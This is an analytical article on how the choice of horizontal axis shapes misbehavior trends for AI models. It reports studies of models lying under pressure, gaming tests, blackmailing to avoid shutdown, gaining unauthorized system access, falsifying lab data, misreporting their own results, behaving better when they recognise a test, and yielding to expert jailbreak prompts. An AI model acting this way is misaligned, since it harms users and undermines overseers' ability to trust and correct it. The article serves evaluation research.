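# Choosing the horizontal axis for trends in AI misbehavior

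## What a misbehavior trend shows and which questions it can answer

Researchers measure how often AI language models lie, cheat on tests or act against instructions, and plot the results for many models on one chart to look for a trend. The vertical axis shows the measured misbehavior. The horizontal axis can show one of several things, such as a model's release date, the amount of computation used to train it, or a score for its general ability. This choice can change the slope of the trend and the forecast for future systems, even when the test results are the same.

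Two findings show the difficulty. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put language models under pressure to say something false and found that models trained with more computation tended to lie more. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), reports that the company's releases of late 2025 misbehaved much less in automated audits than those of the previous May. These trends seem to conflict, because newer models generally take more computation to train than older ones.

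The MASK results and the comparison Leike describes may both be right, because they differ in nearly everything, not only their horizontal axes. MASK counts statements that contradict the answer the model gives when it isn't under pressure. An audit covers many staged situations, such as running a shopping assistant for the dark web or facing an imminent shutdown. The models are largely different too. The newest in the MASK results date from February 2025, and the comparison Leike describes starts in May 2025. Redrawing one plot on the other's axis would therefore remove at most part of the disagreement. Measuring the axis's effect requires keeping the tests and models the same and changing only the axis.

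### What is on the plot

Each point in a misbehavior trend stands for one model, and its height is often a misbehavior rate, the share of test cases in which the model does something its developers or users would not want. For example, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran two Anthropic models in a honeypot, a task built to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.1 took the illicit shortcut in 57% of runs and its successor, Fable 5.2, in 34%. When peralice added a sentence to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rates became 53% and 7%. This doubled the gap between the two models, from 23 percentage points to 46, and would double the slope of a line drawn through them.

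The height can also be an automated audit score. One AI model receives a scenario and tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and another grades the transcript. Leike considers this the best alignment measure available, though a very imperfect one. In Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model), the grades run from 1 to 10, and lower is better. According to a third-party summary, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, Claude Mythos Preview scored about 1.4 on misaligned behavior. This score is an average grade, not a frequency, so very different models could earn it. If all other transcripts were graded 1, an average of 1.4 could come from 40% of transcripts graded 2 or about 4% graded 10.

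Both measures come from staged situations. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, calls such situations stress tests and warns against treating them as ordinary interactions. If a model cheats in a third of honeypot runs, that doesn't mean it cheats a third of its daily users.

The analyst fits a line through the points. Its slope is the change in misbehavior per unit of the horizontal axis, which may be a year, a tenfold increase in computation, or an index point. Real points scatter around any line. For example, in July 2026 Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit, and in September it described the newer Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression.

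A straight line fitted to raw rates eventually predicts a rate below 0 or above 1. Analysts usually avoid this by converting each rate *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), before fitting the line. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the MASK cases, which gives ln(0.266/0.734), or about −1.0. Log-odds are 0 at a rate of 50% and can take any positive or negative value, so every point on the line converts back into a possible rate. A slope of −0.5 per year means that the odds of misbehavior fall by about 40% each year. The formula does not apply directly to audit scores. An analyst can first rescale those scores to run from 0 to 1, but a rescaled score is still a grade rather than a rate of misbehavior.

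The last ingredient is the extrapolation target, the point on the horizontal axis for which we want a forecast. For many people, that point represents superhuman systems, meaning AI systems that outperform the best human experts at the relevant work, including the experts who check it. No model on the plot has reached the target, so the forecast depends on the line staying straight beyond the data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own analysis that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. The fit to past models would not predict such a change.

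### Tendency and ability

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. Misbehavior falls under propensity. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Most of the horizontal axes, however, measure capability or an input to it. The plot is useful only to the extent that the test on the vertical axis measures propensity alone.

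A misbehavior trend often reflects both a model's propensity to misbehave and its ability to do so. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that common propensity tests mix the two whenever their test cases vary in difficulty. A weak model can look well-behaved because it can't misbehave. For instance, MASK counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts a belief the model holds consistently, and small models more often have no consistent belief.

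Conversely, lost capability can be mistaken for bad character. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) examines eight models for emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior that appears after further training on narrow data. Ministral-3-14B shifted furthest toward misbehavior, but it also lost 6.67 percentage points of capability, and according to the paper, part of its score may reflect that loss. Lost capability cannot fully explain the shift, since Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much (5.85 points) and shifted only moderately.

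There is also a formal difference between the two. Test designers commonly model the chance that a test-taker of ability θ solves an item of difficulty *b* as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ−*b*)))

where *a* sets how sharply the chance rises. Taking log-odds of both sides leaves *a*(θ−*b*), a straight line in ability. That is a respectable reason to expect straight lines when the thing on the vertical axis is a capability. For propensities Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, because too little of a tendency can spoil a result as surely as too much. Their example is risk aversion, where a system with far too little is reckless and one with too much is paralyzed. The chance of a good result is then a hill and not a slope. Suppose models become steadily more eager to do as they are told. They might at first break fewer instructions, and later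 start lying because someone asked them to. A straight line fitted to the first stretch would miss the turn entirely.

Tendencies and abilities also come from partly different stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text (and often images or audio) from a huge number of examples. This stage takes weeks or months and a lot of computation, and it produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. They deliberately shape behavior mostly in this stage, but they also shape some of it by accident. As CSIS explains, a model that learns to win rewards may learn to cheat for them. Two models with equal training computation can therefore behave quite differently. Ren and colleagues credit design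 decisions and fine-tuning for the better honesty scores in their data.

Many trend plots include only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. This keeps the plot tidy, but later frontier models also use more computation and are more capable, so it is hard to tell whether misbehavior changes with date, computation or capability.

### Three questions, three axes

People who look at a misbehavior trend usually want to know one of three things, and they do not always say which.

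**What will the models released in a given year do?** Release date is the axis for this question, which someone might ask when drafting rules for next year's models or deciding whether to buy them. A trend by release date reflects the combined effect of everything that changed between releases, including more computation, new post-training methods, and what developers learned from past incidents. Forecasting doesn't require separating these causes, provided they keep changing in the same way.

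Date can predict misbehavior well where model size does not. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models would continue misbehavior already under way. The small Claude 4.5 Haiku declined in about 91% of cases, and the larger, slightly older Claude 4.5 Sonnet in about 76%. The paper suggests this is likely because Haiku's safety training was more recent. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) compared successive model generations at four companies on measures of bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The newer generation showed less bias or sycophancy in 26 of 30 comparisons. An older study by Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more sycophantic. The two findings are compatible because a newer model differs from its predecessor in much more than size.

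**What does scaling alone do, with the same training recipe?** This question matters to anyone who wonders whether developers must keep fighting misbehavior as models grow. A plot against release date can't answer it, since recipes change from year to year. Answering it requires a plot against training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) or a related measure, ideally for models that differ only in scale. The Qwen2.5 family comes fairly close. In the MASK results, its smallest model, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), lied in 15.4% of cases, and its largest, with 72 billion, lied in 49.2%. Some of that rise will be because the larger models have more beliefs to contradict. A plot that mixes companies and years is weaker evidence on this question, even with compute on the axis, because the recipe changes along with the compute.

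**How will a system of a given ability behave, no matter when someone builds it?** The natural axis for this question is a measure of ability. The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes this view in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), arguing that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

Whether a trend is plotted against release date or capability matters when progress changes speed. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its capability index since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If misbehavior falls by a fixed amount per index point, its yearly decline more than doubles at the faster pace, even though the relation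 between capability and misbehavior is unchanged. A forecast by date made before the speed-up would therefore underestimate the decline, while a forecast by capability would still hold.

Optimists and pessimists about AI often talk past each other because they are asking different questions. Leike starts with how models' behavior changes from one release date to the next, and he is optimistic because successive releases are improving and simple interventions work. He adds that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", since they can read and understand what their models produce. Pessimists are typically asking about systems whose work people can no longer check, so they find the audits of 2025 only mildly relevant and can accept every number in Leike's trend without changing their view.

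Whichever horizontal axis is used, a trend in the rate of misbehavior also doesn't measure how much harm each case does. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to that date by a significant margin and, in the same system card, as the model that likely posed its greatest alignment-related risk (see the summary in *Section 4a*). Anthropic's reason was that a more capable model can do more damage on the rarer occasions when it misbehaves. Danger can therefore rise while the misbehavior rate falls. If the rate halves while the harm per case triples, expected harm goes up by half.

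### The candidate axes

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Effective compute multiplies this by a factor for better algorithms, so that models with equal values should be equally capable. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text before post-training. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results on many tests into one number. The evaluation group METR uses a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* uses both ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon.

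Ability scales, unlike years, do not come in equal steps. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that modeling assumptions set the spacing of ECI, as they do for IQ, so ten points near the bottom need not be the same gain in ability as ten near the top. A straight line on such a scale is partly a product of how the scale was built. Availability is mainly a problem for axes based on training, because the public knows little about how developers make most of the advanced models, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

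| Axis | Unit | Can outsiders obtain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | Years | Yes, for every released model |
| Training compute | FLOP, usually on a logarithmic scale | Partly; for many leading models there are only estimates |
| Effective compute | FLOP, adjusted for better algorithms | Only as an estimate that rests on other estimates |
| Pretraining loss | Average prediction error per word fragment, in nats or bits | Yes for downloadable base models; otherwise only if the developer publishes it |
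| Capability index (such as ECI) | Index points | Yes; Epoch AI publishes ECI scores with error ranges |
| Time horizon | Minutes or hours of skilled human work | Yes, for models with published METR results |

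## Plotting against release date

Release date is the easiest axis to use because developers announce it, so no one has to estimate it. Training compute is much harder to determine. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, but Epoch AI can only estimate its training compute, at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a plausible range from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. Dates are also comparable across developers, and they suit forecasts about models released in a particular year.

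Release dates can be imprecise. Two of Epoch AI's datasets put the release of Grok-3 mini 11 weeks apart, on 9 April and 24 June 2025, presumably because developers often release a model in stages. An analyst should apply one rule consistently, such as using the first day of public access. An 11-week error can greatly affect a six-month trend, though it hardly matters over four years.

### What a date stands for

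Release date stands for all the changes developers make between models together, including changes to compute, algorithms, post-training and safety work. Newer models behave differently because of those changes, not because time has passed, since a model stored unchanged for a year will lie as often as it did before.

We can write this down. Let *m* be the log-odds of misbehavior, and let *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on be the things that affect it. The slope against time *t* is then

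d*m*/d*t* = (∂*m*/∂*x*₁)(d*x*₁/d*t*) + (∂*m*/∂*x*₂)(d*x*₂/d*t*) + …

Each term multiplies the strength of one influence by the speed at which developers are changing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that growing compute adds 0.3 to the log-odds each year and safety work subtracts 0.8. The plot shows only the sum, −0.5 per year. If developers then do half as much new safety work each year, the slope shrinks to −0.1, and no one could have predicted that from the earlier data. A flat trend is no more reassuring, since it can result from two strong influences that cancel out.

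### Leike's audit trend

Jan Leike's January 2026 post, *Alignment is not solved*, gives a good example of a trend by release date. The trend starts from a bad period, when some of the first models that developers trained heavily with reinforcement learning (RL) worried him: Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed its test cases, OpenAI's o1 often deceived evaluators, and o3 lied a lot. Most models of that generation were also willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. In early 2025, Leike was nervous enough to write a memo about this inside Anthropic, which he now says aged badly.

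In the automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September 2025) scored much better on alignment than Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (both 22 May), and Opus 4.5 (24 November) scored better still. Leike reports that OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time, and he rates the alignment of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as equal to that of Opus 4.5.

In the audits described in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, an auditor model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, received one of about 600 instructions, each describing something to investigate. It could write the tested model's system prompt, play the user, invent tools and their outputs, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. Sonnet 4.5 also graded the transcripts. Anthropic ran each instruction three times, for about 1,800 investigations per model, and averaged the grades. On overall misaligned behavior, Opus 4.5 did more than 60% better than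 Opus 4.1, which was released less than four months earlier.

Anthropic keeps revising the scenarios and the grading, so scores from different system cards should not be plotted on one line. Older models have to be rerun on the new version of the audit, as they were here. The audit is also in many ways specific to Claude models. To compare developers, Anthropic used a related open-source tool, Petri, with 362 investigations per model and graders from three companies. A preview version of Opus 4.5 led on the safety measures, and the models that came close were mostly other Claude models. GPT-5.2 did not come out until December, so Leike's statement that it had caught up must be based on later tests.

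Leike credits much of the progress to simple, targeted interventions. For example, Anthropic made example data, RL prompts and synthetic data for the reward model to stop the blackmail and similar behavior by AI agents. The measured rate fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. This is encouraging, but it limits how far the trend line should be extended, because the slope reflects what a group of people chose to fix during six months and will hold only while they keep finding and fixing problems. Leike also points out that it would be just as easy to push a model's behavior in a malicious direction.

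Another of Leike's caveats is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic removed a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 suspect tests. The final model was both less suspicious and less misaligned, so Leike's best guess is that awareness explains only a small part of the improvement. Anthropic's studies of the model's internals also suggest that a much less suspicious Opus 4.5 would have scored only slightly worse, and still far better than Opus 4.1. Leike says he cannot speak for other companies' models. He also doesn't extend his trend to superhuman systems, and his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers.

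The caveat about awareness has become more important since he wrote. The blogger thezvi quotes, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic's finding that suppressing this awareness in Opus 4.6 modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behavior, particularly cooperation with misuse. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that Anthropic found signs that recognizing a test had affected the model's behavior in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, released in July 2026, 35% for Mythos 5.1, released in September, and 43% for Mythos 5.2. If awareness rises with release date, some of the later improvement on a dated plot may come from models recognizing the audit. The honeypot runs by peralice are consistent with this, since Fable 5.2 cheated far less once the prompt mentioned a benchmark, while its predecessor's behavior barely changed.

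The trend has also become less regular. A 60% reduction every 16 weeks, roughly the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, would cut the score about twentyfold in a year, but the scores have not fallen that steadily. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did slightly worse than April's Mythos Preview. Opus 5 set a record in July, and Mythos 5.1 scored between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 in September, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. Some of this irregularity comes from putting two product lines, Opus and Mythos, on one curve. Drawing a separate line for each would help, although the Mythos line would still get worse from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.

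### Newer models that did worse under attack

Another comparison by release date is less encouraging. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested two generations of four model families that accept both text and images. They gave every model the same 726 prompts, written by 26 experienced attackers to draw out help with illegal acts, disinformation or unethical behavior. Half of the prompts used images. People who didn't know which model had answered rated each response from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), for a total of 82,256 ratings.

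The usual headline number in such work is the attack success rate. Here it works out as the share of ratings above 1, so a mildly harmful answer counts as much as an extremely harmful one. The study's appendices also allow a stricter count:

| Older and newer model | Rated at all harmful | Rated very or extremely harmful | Flat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9.4% → 5.5% | 63% → 0.4% |
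| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 11% → 19% | 3.2% → 4.4% | 13% → under 2% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 37.6% → 29.2% | 2% → under 1% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 20.5% → 18.2% | 31% → 40% |

The overall attack success rate rose for the two American flagship families and fell slightly for the French and Chinese models. But the result for GPT is fragile. GPT-4o refused most of the prompts outright, whereas GPT-5 almost always engaged with them and usually gave a harmless answer. The share of responses rated mildly harmful rose from 4% for GPT-4o to 14% for GPT-5, while the share rated very or extremely harmful fell by almost half. Raters disagreed most often about whether an answer was harmless or mildly harmful, which determines whether an attack counts as a success. They agreed exactly on 62% of GPT-5's responses, compared with 79% of GPT-4o's. The result also depends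 on the type of prompt, because the success rate of attacks on GPT tripled from 9% to 27% on prompts with images but fell slightly on text-only prompts.

The rise for Claude is harder to dismiss because it appears on both counts, though from a low base. The panel of raters changed between generations, from 17 people to 12, which weakens the comparison for all four families. The main text also gives lower rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 than the appendix does, and using those rates would make both increases larger. With only two models per family, Ford and colleagues can show a change but not a trend, and they had no access to training details that could explain the change.

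Sonnet 4.5 is a great improvement in Leike's comparison and a step back in Ford and colleagues', but the two differ in their tests and starting points. A single hostile prompt is a much narrower test than an audit. Leike compares Sonnet 4.5 with models from May 2025, at the end of what he describes as a worrying stretch, while Ford and colleagues compare it with a model from 2024, before that stretch. Both results would fit a pattern in which misbehavior rose into early 2025 and then partly fell back. A slope by release date means little unless the chart also shows where the series begins and which behavior it measures.

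### Capability grows unevenly

If misbehavior depends on how capable a model is, a calendar year is a poor unit, because some years bring much more capability than others. Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new high on its capability index, ECI, between December 2021 and December 2025, and found that a line with one bend fitted them better than a straight line. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% intervals for the two rates, 6 to 11 points and 13 to 18 points, don't overlap, so the speed-up is fairly secure. The bend could have come anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI didn't test a smooth exponential curve, which might fit just as well.

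A misbehavior trend that is linear in capability would therefore bend in 2024 when plotted by release date. Someone who saw only that plot might mistake the bend for the effect of a new safety method, good or bad.

Individual models can also be more capable than their release dates would predict. Anthropic fitted a line to its own most capable models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year on AECI, its internal version of the index. Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was about 5.8 points above that line, or five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 came out later the same month and was only about 1 point above the line. A dated plot shows these two models side by side, although more than four months of normal progress separates them. This makes Mythos Preview's very good audit score look like a lucky outlier, when it may just be what Anthropic's methods produce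 at that level of capability.

### One date, several models

Developers often release small and large versions of a model together. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano share a release date but score 150, 146 and 141. The nine-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano equals more than seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year, and GPT-5 nano scores slightly below o1, which was released eight months earlier. The six sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, all dated 18 September 2024, score between 87 and 119.

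These vertical stacks add noise and can also bias the trend. Small models tend to lie less on tests such as MASK, so if developers release more small models than the year before, the average lying rate can fall without any model becoming more honest.

A plot against release date can show the same weights twice. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos. A test of cooperation with misuse could therefore give two different results for one training run and one release date.

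The common remedy is to keep only models that set a new capability record, as Epoch AI does for its trend lines. This makes the plot much tidier, but it uses capability to choose the points on a chart that is supposed to show change over time. It also leaves out models that many people will use. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model doesn't advance the company's capability frontier, and rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. A frontier-only plot would omit that increase.

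### Use before release

A model can do good or harm before its release date. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to a real outside system in January 2026. It had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but its test environment was connected by mistake. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, so a plot against release date would place the model after the incident. Anthropic did not find the case until August.

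Developers also use models for ordinary work before release. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's engineers used the models for large software migrations during prerelease testing. This matters because misalignment may be most dangerous when the developer itself is using the model. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it knows about is more likely to come from use inside the company than from use by outside customers.

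If the delay between first internal use and release changes over time, plotting against release date alters the slope of the trend, whereas a constant delay would only shift the trend sideways. For example, if two models enter internal use 24 months apart, and the first is released after six months and the second after two, their release dates are only 20 months apart. The decline per year then looks 20% steeper than it would if plotted against the date of first internal use.

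For questions about risk inside a company, the start of internal use is a better date than public release. Outsiders rarely know that date, though developers could publish it. Anthropic already has a procedure for assessing alignment before internal deployment, which it described in the system card for Mythos Preview. The version tested can also differ from the version released. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models, including a prerelease snapshot of Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research. Plotting the Opus 4.5 result at the public release date would attribute it to a version they did not have.

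### Models that never come out

A plot against release date includes only the models that developers were willing to release. If a developer's tests find that a new model deceives people more often or strays from its authorized tasks, the developer may decide not to release it. The plot then leaves out a model that would probably have been one of the worst recent points on the developer's curve.

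Such a filter can create a trend by itself. For example, a developer's new models might get audit scores spread evenly between 1 and 5 every year, with lower scores better. If the developer releases only models that score below 4 in the first year, the released models average 2.5. If it tightens the limit to 3 in the second year, the average drops to 2, even though its training methods have not improved.

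A milder form of selection happens within each training run. Leike mentions that early snapshots of Opus 4 had record rates of deception, most of which Anthropic removed before release. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 throughout its fine-tuning, and Leike says the company uses audit results to guide its work on reducing misbehavior. The plotted score thus comes from a test that developers had already used to improve the model, and it may understate misbehavior that the test doesn't cover.

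Plotting against release date leaves out shelved models and bad snapshots. That is fine for studying what the public will encounter, because the public encounters only released models. It is a serious fault if the question is what training tends to produce, or how a more capable system will behave when its developers can no longer tell whether it passed their tests. The omitted models are some of the most informative points for those questions, and a developer that wanted its trend taken seriously would publish their scores too.

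## Plotting against training compute

Training compute is only one of the many things that change with release date. A trend against compute can therefore address the narrower question of how misbehavior changes when a developer makes a model larger and trains it for longer.

### Counting the operations

One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Outsiders usually estimate the total for a language model from two quantities:

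training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. To predict one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more operations per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

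Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so *N* should be the number used per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 671 billion parameters would overstate its compute 18-fold.

Analysts plot the logarithm of compute because the amounts differ so much. On an ordinary axis running up to 10²⁶ FLOP, every model below 10²⁴ would sit in the leftmost 1% of the chart. Capability has also tended to rise by roughly similar amounts each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. On a logarithmic axis, the slope is the change in misbehavior per tenfold increase in compute. Uncertainty about a model's compute can still be large on this axis. Epoch AI's plausible range for GPT-5 spans a factor of ten, or one full unit.

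Two models trained with equal compute can still differ in strength if one developer split it poorly between model size and training data. A common rule of thumb is that about 20 tokens per parameter is best. Developers often go far beyond that because a smaller model costs less to run. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Some analysts correct for this with "scaled" FLOP, the compute that a well-balanced model would have needed to predict text equally well. Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and its scaled figure is about half of that or less than a fifth, depending on which published formula for prediction error one uses. The correction moves overtrained models to the left and leaves well-balanced ones in place, so it can change the slope of the trend.

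The formula covers only pretraining, so it omits reinforcement learning (RL), the compute that other models use to write synthetic training data, and the compute a reasoning model uses at run time. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes a shift by major companies from larger pretraining runs toward reasoning at run time, which has made these omissions more serious. For example, the formula puts DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1 at the same point because DeepSeek made R1 by applying RL to the base model it also used for V3. Yet in the MASK tests, V3 lied in 53.5% of cases and R1 in 42.9%.

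### Why compute is worth plotting

Developers choose how much compute to use, so they know where a planned model will lie on this axis before they train it, although they can't set its capability score directly. Legislators like compute for similar reasons, and Caputo notes that AI laws in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China have largely assumed that more pretraining leads to more advanced systems. Forecasters use it too. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested methods that predict AI agents' benchmark scores directly from inputs such as compute or release date.

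Plotting against compute also lets researchers use the closest thing to an experiment on scale, a series of models of different sizes that one developer trains on the same data with the same post-training. The experiment is imperfect because developers sometimes train the small models to imitate the large ones.

### Lying and compute in MASK

Tests of truthfulness can easily measure knowledge instead. For example, Ren and colleagues recount that larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA, an older test built around popular misconceptions, because they repeated the misconceptions more often. The trend later reversed with even larger models, so extrapolating from the early results would have predicted the wrong direction.

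Ren and colleagues designed MASK to separate lies from errors. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to state something false. To find out what the model believes, the researchers also ask about the proposition three times without pressure, and they add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. An AI judge identifies the answer in each response, and a program compares them. A statement under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, while a belief that contradicts the facts counts as an error, so a model that repeats a falsehood it believes is inaccurate but honest. Evasive answers don't count as lies, and neither do cases where the model has no consistent belief. When people labeled 150 examples, they agreed with the automated result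 86.4% of the time.

Ren and colleagues then compared the scores of 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families with their training compute. Models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (Spearman correlation of +87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). They define honesty as the share of cases without a lie.

A Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so it is the same for raw and logarithmic compute, but it gives no slope and can't produce a forecast. It is +100% if the models come in the same order on both measures and −100% if the orders are opposite. With 27 models, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about −26% to −81% for honesty. The real uncertainty is greater because models from one family resemble each other. For this set of models, the direction of the correlation is fairly secure, but its strength is uncertain.

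The individual scores show how much the recipe matters. Llama 3.1 405B took over ten times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 but lied about half as often, in 28.0% of cases. A line through those two points falls by about 1.0 in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute. By contrast, the rise in lying across the Qwen2.5 family, from 15.4% to 49.2%, works out at about 0.8 per tenfold increase if all sizes saw the same amount of text. The same test thus gives slopes of opposite sign, depending on which models one compares. To estimate the effect of scale, an analyst should give each family its own starting level:

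log-odds of misbehavior = *a*(family) + *b* × log₁₀(compute)

The slope *b* then comes only from differences within families, so a company with unusually honest models can't tilt the line.

Small models' lack of consistent beliefs is unlikely to explain the whole rise in lying across the Qwen2.5 models. If the largest model held a consistent belief in 90% of cases, the smallest would have to hold one in only 28% for the two to lie at the same rate in the cases where they held one. Dividing the number of lies by the number of cases with a consistent belief would largely correct for this difference.

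Later evidence on lying is sparse and comes from different tests. On a wider set of honeypots, peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, a smaller model. But Fable 5.2 seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5. In some runs it misreported the numbers in its own code, which at first misled peralice into thinking that the graders had flagged honest work. These results are tentative, from a few days' work, but they suggest that a larger model can be much better on one kind of misbehavior and no better on another.

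### Larger siblings in other tests

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents break rules to meet a performance target. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent must recruit at least 50 eligible patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualify. Some agents rewrote the other patients' lab results. Each scenario has two versions, one that demands the target and one that only makes it attractive. Four AI judges rated how serious each agent's conduct was, and intentional violations counted as misbehavior.

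The tests include two pairs of models from one family. The researchers also asked each model, in a separate session, to judge its own violations, which allows a stricter count:

| Family | Model | Violations | Violations the model itself later judged unethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 20b (smaller) | 28.8% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss | 120b (larger) | 36.2% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.6 | 27B (smaller) | 43.8% | 31.3% |
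| Qwen3.6 | Max-Preview (larger) | 28.8% | 27.5% |

The larger gpt-oss model did worse and the larger Qwen model did better. With 80 runs per model, the gpt-oss difference is six runs and could easily be chance, while the Qwen difference of 12 runs is borderline. On the stricter count, which includes only violations the model recognized, the gpt-oss gap doubles and most of the Qwen gap disappears, because in both families the larger model recognized more of its own violations. So whether larger models look better depends partly on whether unrecognized violations are counted.

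The effect of size can also change from one generation to the next. In the previous Qwen generation, the smaller model misbehaved in 39.2% of runs and the larger in 35.4%, a gap of about 4 points that grew to 15 in the newer generation. Li and colleagues speculate that pushing a small model hard for capability may leave less room for safety training, but they haven't tested this.

Anthropic has published a longer series in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Jared Kaplan, December 2026), which gives audit results for four Claude models that went through post-training together. A Chinese account of the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the misalignment scores from the smallest model to the largest: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Lower scores are better, so the larger models behaved better. Kaplan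 attributes this to stronger base models generalizing better from alignment training. Similarly, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was less aligned than the company's more capable Opus and Mythos models.

Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the model most aware of being tested. According to cheema, test awareness affected behavior in 36% of audit transcripts for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, the counterpart of Fable 5.2. This difference could explain the small step from Opus to Fable, but it is a less plausible explanation for the larger step from Sonnet to Opus, unless awareness also rose sharply there. The series is good evidence that scale doesn't have to make models worse when the training recipe is careful. However, the models can only be ranked by compute, not plotted against it, because Anthropic hasn't published the compute used for each one.

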